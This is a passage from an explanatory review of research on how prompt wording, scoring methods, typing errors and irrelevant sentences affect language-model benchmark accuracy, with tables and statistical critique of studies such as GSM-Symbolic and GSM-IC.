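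The other benchmarks require written answers. The templates for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, imitate styles ranging from a fairy tale to a television quiz. Those for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, put a sentence of encouragement before the question. The MATH templates differ only in their headings and solved examples.

Hua and colleagues then scored the models in two ways. The first used the usual methods: log-likelihood scoring for multiple choice, word overlap for NarrativeQA and a program that compares formulas for MATH. SimpleQA had no usual method. The second used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

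On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the LLM judge. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 with the judge, probably a misprint for 0.017, since twelve scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 0.025 apart.) Guessing among four options would achieve an accuracy of 0.25, yet about 90 per cent of Gemma-2's written replies were correct. If a template leads the model to begin its reply with something other than an option, the probabilities of the options directly after the prompt may be a poor guide to the one it would go on to name.

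The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between two templates.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
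| SimpleQA | none | none | 0.81 |

For multiple choice, the usual scoring covers only the four open models, so its results should be compared with the middle column. Using the judge made a large difference on ARC-Challenge but left the correlation on GPQA at 0.50. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.80, so the order on GPQA still changed considerably between templates. The higher figures in the last column are probably due largely to the commercial models, which are clearly stronger and therefore stay ranked above the open ones.

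An LLM judge is not the only remedy. On MATH, a program that recognises when two differently written formulas are equal produced rankings as stable as the judge's. But MATH is an easier test, because its templates vary less than those for the other benchmarks.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether a lenient judge or the greater robustness of newer models could explain the results. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced almost the same averages and standard deviations on ARC-Challenge. An older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, also varied much less under the judge. Its standard deviation fell from 0.141 with the usual scoring to 0.018, and its average accuracy rose from 37 to 56 per cent, so the usual scoring had missed many of its correct answers too.

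This is strong evidence that a wide spread under log-likelihood scoring does not show that a model loses knowledge when the template changes. The same objection applies to many of the FormatSpread results, which also used log-likelihood scoring.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Although these averages were stable, answers to individual questions still changed, as the paper's own human check shows. Hua and colleagues took one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Three students marked each of these 3,600 answers as right or wrong, and the majority decided. The mark was the same under all 12 templates for 73 per cent of the questions. The share was 88 per cent on SimpleQA, 86 per cent on ARC-Challenge, 68 per cent on MATH and 52 per cent on GPQA.

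Gemma-2 answered nearly half of the GPQA questions correctly under some prompt templates and incorrectly under others. An unreliable LLM judge can't be the cause, because people marked these answers. They also agreed closely with one another on GPQA. The count understates how often the answer changed, because it leaves out switches from one wrong option to another.

Hua and colleagues nevertheless regard the check as evidence of stability. They point to Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all marks agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Between templates it was 0.81 for all six benchmarks together. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, the probability that two randomly chosen templates lead to different marks on a question is

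$$d=(1-\kappa)\cdot 2p(1-p)\le\frac{1-\kappa}{2}.$$

With $\kappa=0.81$, that is at most 9 per cent, and on GPQA, where $\kappa$ was 0.67, at most 16 per cent. Both descriptions are correct, because switching between two templates rarely changes whether an answer is right, but twelve templates give each question many chances for the result to change.

The same formula shows how the average score can barely change even when the marks on individual questions do. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 had $p\approx0.9$ and $\kappa\approx0.77$, so two templates should lead to different marks on about 4 per cent of the questions, or just under 50 of the 1,172 in the test set. If each of these is equally likely to favour either template, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50}\approx7$ questions, or 0.6 percentage points. For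 a single template, the standard deviation is $0.6/\sqrt2\approx0.4$ points, compared with the observed 0.5. This is a rough estimate, because the kappa comes from only 50 questions, but it suggests that each template helped on some questions and hurt on others, with none much better than another overall.

A template that helps on some questions and hurts on others is what statisticians call an interaction. Write the score on example $i$ under template $t$ as

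$$Y_{it}=\mu+a_i+b_t+c_{it},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ measures how easy the example is, $b_t$ how good the template is in general, and $c_{it}$ how well this template suits this example. Averaging over many examples makes the $c_{it}$ cancel and leaves only $b_t$, so a comparison of averages can't detect the interaction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measured it in four models from two families. It accounted for 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples, and for more than 70 per cent on two benchmarks, ANLI (whether one text follows from another) and WiC (whether a word has the same sense in two sentences). A single template was rarely the best or the worst on all examples.

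Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-4o when they varied the politeness of the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, they began the prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", and asked each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per wording at temperature zero. On single questions, the share of correct answers differed by up to 60 percentage points, sometimes favouring "Please" and sometimes "I order". These differences balanced out over the whole set.

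Running each wording 100 times matters because GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers even to identical prompts. With that many runs, the standard error of the difference between two wordings is at most seven points, so random variation can't explain a gap of 60 points. Meincke and colleagues picked out the ten largest differences in each direction, though, so a typical question would show a smaller one. Politeness doesn't raise the score on the whole benchmark, and a user with a single question can't tell beforehand which wording would help.

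The averages of some 2026 models also seem to change little when the questions are reworded. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask models whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged. In one scene, rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. To check their results, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword all 285 questions. Two other models compared each rewording with its original, and either could reject it for changing the meaning, losing a condition, using unnatural English or changing too little. After these rejections, 262 pairs remained.

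Each model answered every version four times. The share of answers that put the person or animal first fell by 3.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.1 for Kimi K3, and rose by 2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash. All three 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero, so the check found no reliable shift in these models. The intervals are wide, though, and the one for GLM 5.3 Flash runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 9.1.

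This check, too, compares averages. With each wording, GLM 5.3 Flash put the person or animal first at least once on 105 of the 262 questions (40.08 per cent), but these may not be the same 105 questions.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so it might be prompt-sensitive too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues took judge prompts from earlier work and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became a question about whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, acted as judges on 12 datasets, with the temperature close to zero.

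Subasic and colleagues found that when a model judge received the same prompt five times, its verdicts agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. With five different wordings, kappa fell to 0.40 on average across tasks and models, although they give 0.24 elsewhere. Ten people hired to mark answers under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Some of the judges' inconsistency may not be a fault, because other readers rated the equivalence of the paraphrased prompts at only 76 out of 100.

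Agreement depended on the task:

| What the judge rates | Scale | Kappa between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 |
| Whether a reply in a conversation is understandable | yes or no | 0.31 |
| Overall quality of an open-ended reply | 1–10 | 0.28 |
| Overall quality of a reply in a conversation | yes or no | 0.26 |

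Rewording the judge's prompt could also change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rate four models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, under five wordings. For correctness on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, models changed rank in 43.3 per cent of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On one set of everyday conversations, the ranking never changed. Each test used only 100 samples, so models of similar quality could easily change places.

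These results are weaker evidence against LLM judges than they might seem, because Hua and colleagues asked their judge whether a reply matched a known answer, which leaves much less to interpretation than a mark from 1 to 5. Its verdicts agreed with the students' marks at a kappa of 0.92, though only at 0.67 on NarrativeQA. But Hua and colleagues did not paraphrase the judge's prompt, so they did not test how much its verdicts depend on the wording.

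Subasic and colleagues also found that no wording was clearly better than the others. On three datasets with human ratings, the best wording raised the correlation with those ratings by only 0.00 to 0.02 over the original. Here too, rewording changed individual verdicts but barely changed the overall result.

Taking the verdict produced by more than half of the five wordings, instead of a plain average, raised the correlation with human ratings. On one dataset it rose from 0.54 to 0.63. But on graded scales, no verdict had a majority in 41 per cent of cases. If the comparison leaves those cases out, some of the improvement may come from dropping the hardest ones.

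Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 on 400 examples to find out whether newer models have the same problem. The two models agreed well on objective tasks (a kappa of 0.82) but poorly on summaries (0.25). This is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 is sensitive to the wording of a judge prompt, because two models can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent across wordings.

### Human readers and reworded instructions

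The annotators in that study were more consistent than the models, but survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on how a question is phrased and how its options are ordered. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, therefore gave people and models the same reworded instructions and compared how much their answers changed.

Li and colleagues chose tasks on which people often disagree, such as rating how offensive a comment is or naming the emotion in a text. Five open models, the largest of them LLaMA-3.3-70B, answered each prompt 100 times per text. Ten annotators from the United States also rated each combination of prompt and text. The researchers compared whole distributions of answers, so ordinary disagreement between annotators did not count as an effect of the prompt.

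Some edits should make no difference to a person, such as a synonym, a typing error or a reversed list of labels. Others might reasonably change the answer, such as a different set of labels, an added definition or an instruction to respond fast. People and models both gave noticeably different answers when given a different set of labels. Typing errors and reversing the order of the labels affected people less than models.

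Changing the set of labels changes the task, because a rater choosing among six degrees of offensiveness is answering a different question from one choosing among four. A resulting change in answers is not a defect. Typing errors and label order do not change the task, and models were more sensitive to them than people were. This is evidence against the idea that prompt sensitivity merely reproduces how people respond to wording. However, Li and colleagues tested people on only ten prompts for each of two tasks, and chose six of the ten by how strongly they had affected the models, so the size of the difference may not hold for other prompts.

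### What the dispute settles

Hua and colleagues are right about the averages they measured. When only the text around a question changes, a scoring method that recognises correct answers in any form removes most of the variation in a model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge. A 50-point spread under log-likelihood scoring should not count as evidence about what a model knows until someone has marked its written replies.

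The experiment by Hua and colleagues provides much less evidence about rewording the question itself, because none of their templates does that. PromptSET does reword questions, as do Faghih and colleagues, whose paraphrases changed some marks even for GPT-4.1. Hua and colleagues also don't explain the flips on individual questions. These flips were most common on GPQA, the hardest of the multiple-choice benchmarks, as one would expect if wording matters most when a model is unsure. If so, a stronger model may look stable on an old benchmark but still change its answers to questions at the limit of its ability.

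## Typing errors and how they break up words

A typing error usually leaves a question readable, but it can change the tokens that a model receives. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that errors in one word in ten could lower accuracy by 28 points, while filler words such as "um" made almost no difference. They argue that a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, which distract the model. Some of the errors also changed the numbers in arithmetic problems, which probably contributed to the largest losses.

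### Wrong keys, swapped letters and fillers

Each affected word contained one error. A wrong key turned "explains" into "expkains", and a swap turned "melted" into "meltde". The fillers were added without changing the existing words. Four open models answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with greedy decoding. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, when the errors or fillers affected 10 per cent of the words.

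| Model | Unchanged (%) | Wrong keys (%) | Swapped letters (%) | Fillers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |

The other benchmarks were HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical problems). On these, swaps lowered scores about as much as wrong keys did, by between 7 and 16 points on average. On GSM8K, swaps lowered scores by 24 points and wrong keys by 13.

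When 30 per cent of the words contained errors, average accuracy across all models and benchmarks fell from 74 per cent to below 40 per cent. Guessing would get about half of the BoolQ and PIQA questions right, so the models had little ability left.

Typing errors lowered the scores of larger models less. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points on GSM8K to swaps but only one to wrong keys. Averaged over the four benchmarks, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning lost 9.3 points to wrong keys and 5.0 to swaps.

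In Korean, a wrong key damages a letter inside a syllable block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily in four models as such errors increased, and that larger models did no better. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors on the keyboards of several languages and tested 18 open models. Performance fell most on tasks that require reasoning or a written answer.

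### Errors that change the numbers

Swapping two digits turns 48 into 84, and a model that reads 84 may correctly solve a different problem. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the original GSM8K problem and then received a version with swaps. When a swap affected a number, 77 per cent of the answers became wrong, compared with 33 per cent otherwise. Swaps in numbers can change the problem itself, which would explain why swapping characters did so much more damage than wrong keys on GSM8K but not elsewhere.

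An experiment that left the digits unchanged supports this reading. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, among them Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, neighbouring-key errors lowered scores by 4.2 points on average, and swaps by only 1.9. Fillers lowered scores by 3.4 points, more than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, probably because Hu and colleagues inserted one after about every four tokens.

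The number of errors matters too, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When Hu and colleagues varied the number of errors, accuracy barely changed until about 12 per cent of the words contained one. With an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 30 to 40 points. Zhu and colleagues measured a fall of 54 points for Llama-3.1-8B with wrong-key errors in only 30 per cent of the words, though some of those errors may have changed digits as well.

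### From a typing error to a wrong answer

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give an example of how a word breaks up. "Young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg", and neither has anything to do with age. According to Zhu and colleagues, such a split leads to a wrong answer in the following way:

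1. The pieces replace the token for the whole word. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding, so the model now starts from the wrong content.
2. In each layer, the model gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens in proportion. This is called attention, and the rare pieces attract a lot of it.
3. The weights add up to 1, so the words that contain the evidence receive less.
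4. The model answers from damaged content and incomplete evidence.

If $s_{ij}$ is the model's score for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, the weight is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

A higher score for a fragment therefore lowers the weight of every other token. Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion and measure it by the share of total weight that goes to damaged tokens. With swaps in 10 per cent of the words, that share averaged 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 31 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B. Yet both models lost 28 points on GSM8K, so the amount of diversion poorly predicts the loss in score. The comparison is imperfect because the two models are built differently.

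In an example from Zhu and colleagues, wrong-key typos lengthened an arithmetic problem from 48 tokens to 63. The fragments of the mistyped words received 67 per cent of the attention in four of the middle layers, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 instead of 14. This example is extreme, as wrong-key typos added only three tokens on average in a larger sample of GSM8K problems.

### Is the splitting to blame?

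Misspelled prompts are also longer, so Zhu and colleagues checked whether length alone could cause the losses. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer five versions of each of 500 GSM8K problems, including one padded with neutral words to match the length of the misspelled versions.

| Version | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59 | 69.4 |
| Fillers | 63 | 68.6 |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2 |
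| Wrong keys | 62 | 64.2 |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2 |

Extra length clearly did little harm, but there is only slightly more evidence that splitting words was harmful. Prompts with wrong-key errors scored two points below the padded prompts, a difference of ten problems that could easily be chance. Prompts with swapped letters had as many broken-up words as those with wrong-key errors, yet they scored above the padded prompts. If splitting words caused the harm, they should have scored below them.

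The results also don't match the main experiment, where the same rate of swaps lowered the same model's score by 28 points instead of one. Wrong keys lowered it by 5 points here, 18 in the main experiment and 38 in a separate test on 100 problems. Zhu and colleagues do not explain these differences.

They rely more on a regression over 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the original question correctly. For each case, they measured the new tokens as a share of the original prompt's length. An increase of one standard deviation in this share multiplied the odds of a flip from right to wrong by 1.93, or by 2.84 after controlling for the change in length. The figure for attention diversion was only 1.26. But the regression combines prompts with errors in 5 to 30 per cent of their words and does not control for the number of errors. A prompt with more errors has more fragments, but it has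 also lost more letters and probably more of its numbers.

A better test splits words without misspelling them. For example, a program can replace the usual single token "probable" with "prob" and "able". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split whole prompts into smaller tokens than usual. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell by 11.7 points, and by 16.0 when every letter was a separate token. Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell by 6.1 and 8.5 points respectively.

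Splitting words therefore does some harm, but splitting them throughout the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance less than misspelling a tenth of them did in the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The set-ups differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the misspellings probably also did harm in some way other than splitting words.

Missing letters may be part of the reason typing errors lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared errors that changed the same share of a prompt's characters, and found that replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. A swap breaks up a word but keeps all its letters. Across 18 kinds of change, accuracy also correlated much more strongly with how many of the original tokens remained (0.79) than with how many new ones appeared (−0.28).

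Zhu and colleagues found that splitting words is not enough to lower accuracy. They gave Llama-3.3-70B prompts with the kind of errors that software makes when it reads scanned pages. These errors broke up more words than swaps did, yet accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems was 91 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for swaps and 95 per cent for clean text. They attribute this to the model having seen such fragments before. It is at least as plausible that swaps lowered accuracy more because they also swapped digits.

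Models seem to learn to handle split words during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2 7B through its training and found that its results on re-split programming problems improved along with its ordinary results, most sharply at instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models a prompt split into single letters, the models responded with misspellings such as "haviin". They apparently treated the prompt as badly spelled text and continued in the same style, which a tuned model has learned not to do.

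### Restoring attention, content or both

To find out whether the damage comes from the wrong content or from misdirected attention, Zhu and colleagues repaired each separately inside the model. They ran a model on the clean prompt and saved its attention scores. Then they ran it on the version with swaps and inserted the saved scores, the embeddings of the original tokens, or both. If $A$ is accuracy, the share of the loss that a repair recovers is

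$$\frac{A_{\text{repaired}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

Each model answered 100 GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage recovered, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative value means that the repair made results worse.

| Model | Loss (points) | Attention only | Content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41 (−88 to −8) | 56 (24 to 88) | 71 (41 to 103) |
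| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25 (−87 to 10) | 25 (−8 to 56) | 54 (17 to 94) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59 (−164 to −3) | −27 (−100 to 15) | 45 (9 to 79) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164 (−625 to −64) | 21 (−100 to 83) | −50 (−300 to 18) |

Restoring attention alone reduced accuracy further in every model, significantly in three. Zhu and colleagues reason that a model retrieves the wrong information when it attends to the right place but finds the wrong token there. They conclude that attention and content are coupled, so a remedy has to repair both.

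The table only partly supports that. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the content alone recovered over half of the loss, and also restoring attention helped with only about five more problems out of 100. In Qwen3.5-9B, restoring both did not help. The intervals are so wide that most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Restoring the content also puts back any digits that the swaps had changed, so some of the recovery may be unrelated to broken words.

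There is better evidence that models need the attention they pay to fragments. When Zhu and colleagues suppressed attention to unusual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, suggest why. They gave models correctly spelled text split into single letters and found that the early layers combined the letters into something close to the usual whole-word tokens. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in those layers weakened this recovery and reduced accuracy. A model probably has to reassemble a misspelled word in a similar way, which it can't do without attending to the pieces.

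### Spell-checking and self-repair

One remedy for typing errors is to correct them before the model answers. Zhu and colleagues tried a spell-checker, a warning in the prompt that the text might contain errors, and self-repair, in which Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the prompt before answering it. They also had the larger Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the prompts. Each figure is the change in the number of correct answers out of 100, calculated from the recovery rates they report.

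| Remedy | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning about errors | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Rewriting by Llama-3.3-70B | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spell-checker's effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Hu and colleagues found that 7.5 per cent of answers changed when they ran unchanged questions twice, even with greedy decoding. A spell-checker can also replace a misspelling with the wrong word, which removes the evidence of a typing error. It can't repair a number changed from 48 to 84, because both are valid.

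Self-repair raised the score on GSM8K questions with wrong-key typos but reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 73 per cent to 13 per cent or less. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to changes the model made to the passage. That can't be the whole reason, because guessing between yes and no would score around 50 per cent. Many replies probably contained no usable answer.

A more careful program flagged words that were rare, surprising or unusually fragmented, and replaced them with similar common words. It restored the original word about two-thirds of the time, but it also changed many correct words and did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the four models on either benchmark. Only putting back the original tokens restored accuracy fully, because that gives the model the clean prompt.

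### Reasoning before answering

A model that works through a problem step by step has more chances to notice and correct an error. Asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42 to 90 per cent, but swaps reduced this to 70. Without the reasoning, swaps lowered accuracy only from 42 to 40 per cent, since the model failed most of the problems anyway. Reasoning helped on damaged prompts too, but it did not remove the loss, and it can't do so when a swap has changed a number in the problem.

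Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to wrong-key errors when it used extended reasoning. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the loss was 14.7 points with extended reasoning and 9.3 without it, although accuracy on clean prompts was almost the same. They suggest that the model carries an early misreading through more steps. However, they tested only 100 questions per benchmark, so the 5.4-point difference has a standard error of roughly three points. The effect was also inconsistent, since extended reasoning increased the loss from 6 to 23 points on HellaSwag but halved it from 16 to 8 on PIQA. They could not trace the cause because they had no access to GPT-5.4's attention weights, and all the evidence for attention diversion comes from open models.

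Hu and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems whose digits were protected from typos. With reasoning mode on, the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos fell from 6.8 points to 1.8, and the loss from random wrong letters disappeared. This too is a small test of a single model. The two experiments suggest that reasoning can repair a misspelled word when the rest of the sentence makes the intended word clear, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably.

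### Adding a polite, random or insulting word

The fillers that Zhu and colleagues added were harmless, but a single odd word at the end of the prompt can do more damage. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (May 2026), Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues appended one word to each of 900 questions from GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or rude to varying degrees. They tested seven models, limiting each to a one-token answer, then repeated the test with free replies.

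| Added word | GPT-5-nano, one token (%) | GPT-5-nano, free reply (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one token (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, free reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 76.2 | 59.1 | 79.4 |
| Polite | 63.3 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 80.4 |
| Random | 60.3 | 74.6 | 45.9 | 77.7 |
| Mildly rude | 62.9 | 75.3 | 59.6 | 79.3 |
| Insulting | 62.4 | 76.5 | 56.3 | 78.8 |
| Obscene | 62.0 | 75.3 | 46.9 | 77.5 |

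With one-token answers, adding words like "banana" lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 13 points, about as much as adding obscenities. Rudeness therefore can't be the main problem, although accuracy fell steadily in four of the seven models as the added word became ruder. Polite words didn't significantly improve accuracy in any model. Meincke and colleagues likewise found that "please" makes no difference to GPT-4o's overall score.

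Most of the effect depends on the one-token limit. When the models could reply freely, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than two points to random words and obscenities. These losses were still statistically significant, but none of GPT-5-nano's were. With one-token answers, an obscenity at the end of the question reduced Gemini's accuracy by 21 per cent of its original value, compared with 7 per cent at the beginning and 2 per cent in the middle. The model may be reacting to a word at the end instead of answering the question, because that word comes just before the only token it can write.

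Shimgekar and colleagues also traced the effect inside three small open models. They divided the models' internal features into those that stayed stable when the added word changed and those that varied. Added words made the variable features more active and, in most cases, gave them more influence on the answer. The increase in activity is partly due to the method, which selected these features because their activity varied with the added word. The increase in influence is better evidence, but on MMLU, influence fell when the added words were random or mildly rude.

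## Adding a sentence to an arithmetic problem

An extra sentence can do more damage than a filler or a stray word, because it may give the model another number to calculate with. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, give an example about picking fruit. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. They then added that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the small ones:

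$$44+58+(88-5)=185.$$

The small kiwis still count toward the total, so the expected answer remains 190. But a reader might well wonder why the problem mentions their size. Researchers disagree about whether the mistake shows that the models can't reason.

### Irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC

An earlier experiment used sentences that were easier to dismiss. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago as a multiple of Jessica's.

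The researchers used templates to generate 58,052 such variants, which form the GSM-IC benchmark. The added sentences differed in whether they fitted the topic, whether they mentioned someone connected to a character, and whether their number was similar in size to those in the original problem. The researchers checked by hand that the correct answers stayed the same. They then tested OpenAI's Codex on 4,000 variants, about 40 per problem.

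| Method | Original problems (%) | With an irrelevant sentence (%) | Problems solved in every variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no solved example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Step by step, one solved example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Splitting the problem into sub-questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Writing a Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| Sub-questions, majority vote of 20 replies | 99.0 | 93.4 | 45.0 |

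The last column is a strict measure, since one mistake in about 40 variants counts as a failure. The original scores are also higher than they would be on typical problems, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their methods had solved. The step-by-step prompt that scored 95 per cent on these problems scored only 60 per cent on GSM8K as a whole. Some of the loss would therefore probably have appeared after any edit, even a harmless one.

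The content of the added sentence mattered, and that selection doesn't explain why. With step-by-step prompting, Codex solved 81 per cent of the variants when the sentence was off topic, such as one about a shoe size, and 63 per cent when it was on topic. Sentences about a character's relative or neighbour lowered accuracy more than sentences about a stranger.

Telling Codex to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised the step-by-step score from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent. The majority vote helped much more. At least one of the 20 replies was correct for 99.7 per cent of the variants, so the model could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

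### GSM-Symbolic and the 65-point drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a further test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Every prompt included eight example problems with step-by-step solutions.

| Model | New names and numbers (%) | With an irrelevant clause (%) | Loss (points) |
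|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The paper's often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points. It is the difference between Phi-3-mini's 83.7 per cent on the original GSM8K and its 18.0 per cent on the problems with an added sentence. Those problems also have new names and numbers, which account for about three of the points.

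Even o1-preview, the strongest model in the test, made mistakes like the one about the kiwis. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the added fact is that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The model took 10 per cent off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Adding solved examples to the prompt did not reliably help. Eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant clause, helped some weak models but made little difference to others. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried solved examples of eight other problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. These did not help Llama-3-8B and slightly lowered Phi-3's score.

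### How much change a model tolerates

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the same 100 problems but varied the amount of change as well as its type. A language model wrote 5,673 variants, and automatic checks accepted 4,473. Each variant had to keep the original numbers, and an LLM judge had to confirm that sentences added as irrelevant were irrelevant.

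There are seven types of change, each with five levels of severity. For most types, the level depends on how much of the text changed. If the original and the variant have $T$ characters in total and $M$ characters match, the magnitude is

$$m=1-\frac{2M}{T}.$$

Adding a 50-character sentence to a 200-character problem gives $m=1-400/450=0.11$, and adding 200 characters gives 0.33. The measure doesn't reflect how likely a sentence is to mislead a model, so the clause about the small kiwis would count as a mild change because it is short.

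A model's collapse point is the lowest level $k$ at which its accuracy $A_k$ falls below 80 per cent of its accuracy $A_0$ on the unchanged problems:

$$\mathrm{CP}=\min\{k: A_k<0.8\,A_0\}.$$

The threshold is 78.4 per cent for o4-mini, which solved 98.0 per cent of the unchanged problems, and 57.8 per cent for Phi-4-mini, which solved 72.3 per cent. The table shows percentage accuracy, weighted so that larger changes count more, with any collapse point in brackets.

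| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 (2) |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 (1) | 72.9 |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 (3) | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 (5) | 74.0 (5) | 69.2 (2) | 56.1 (4) |
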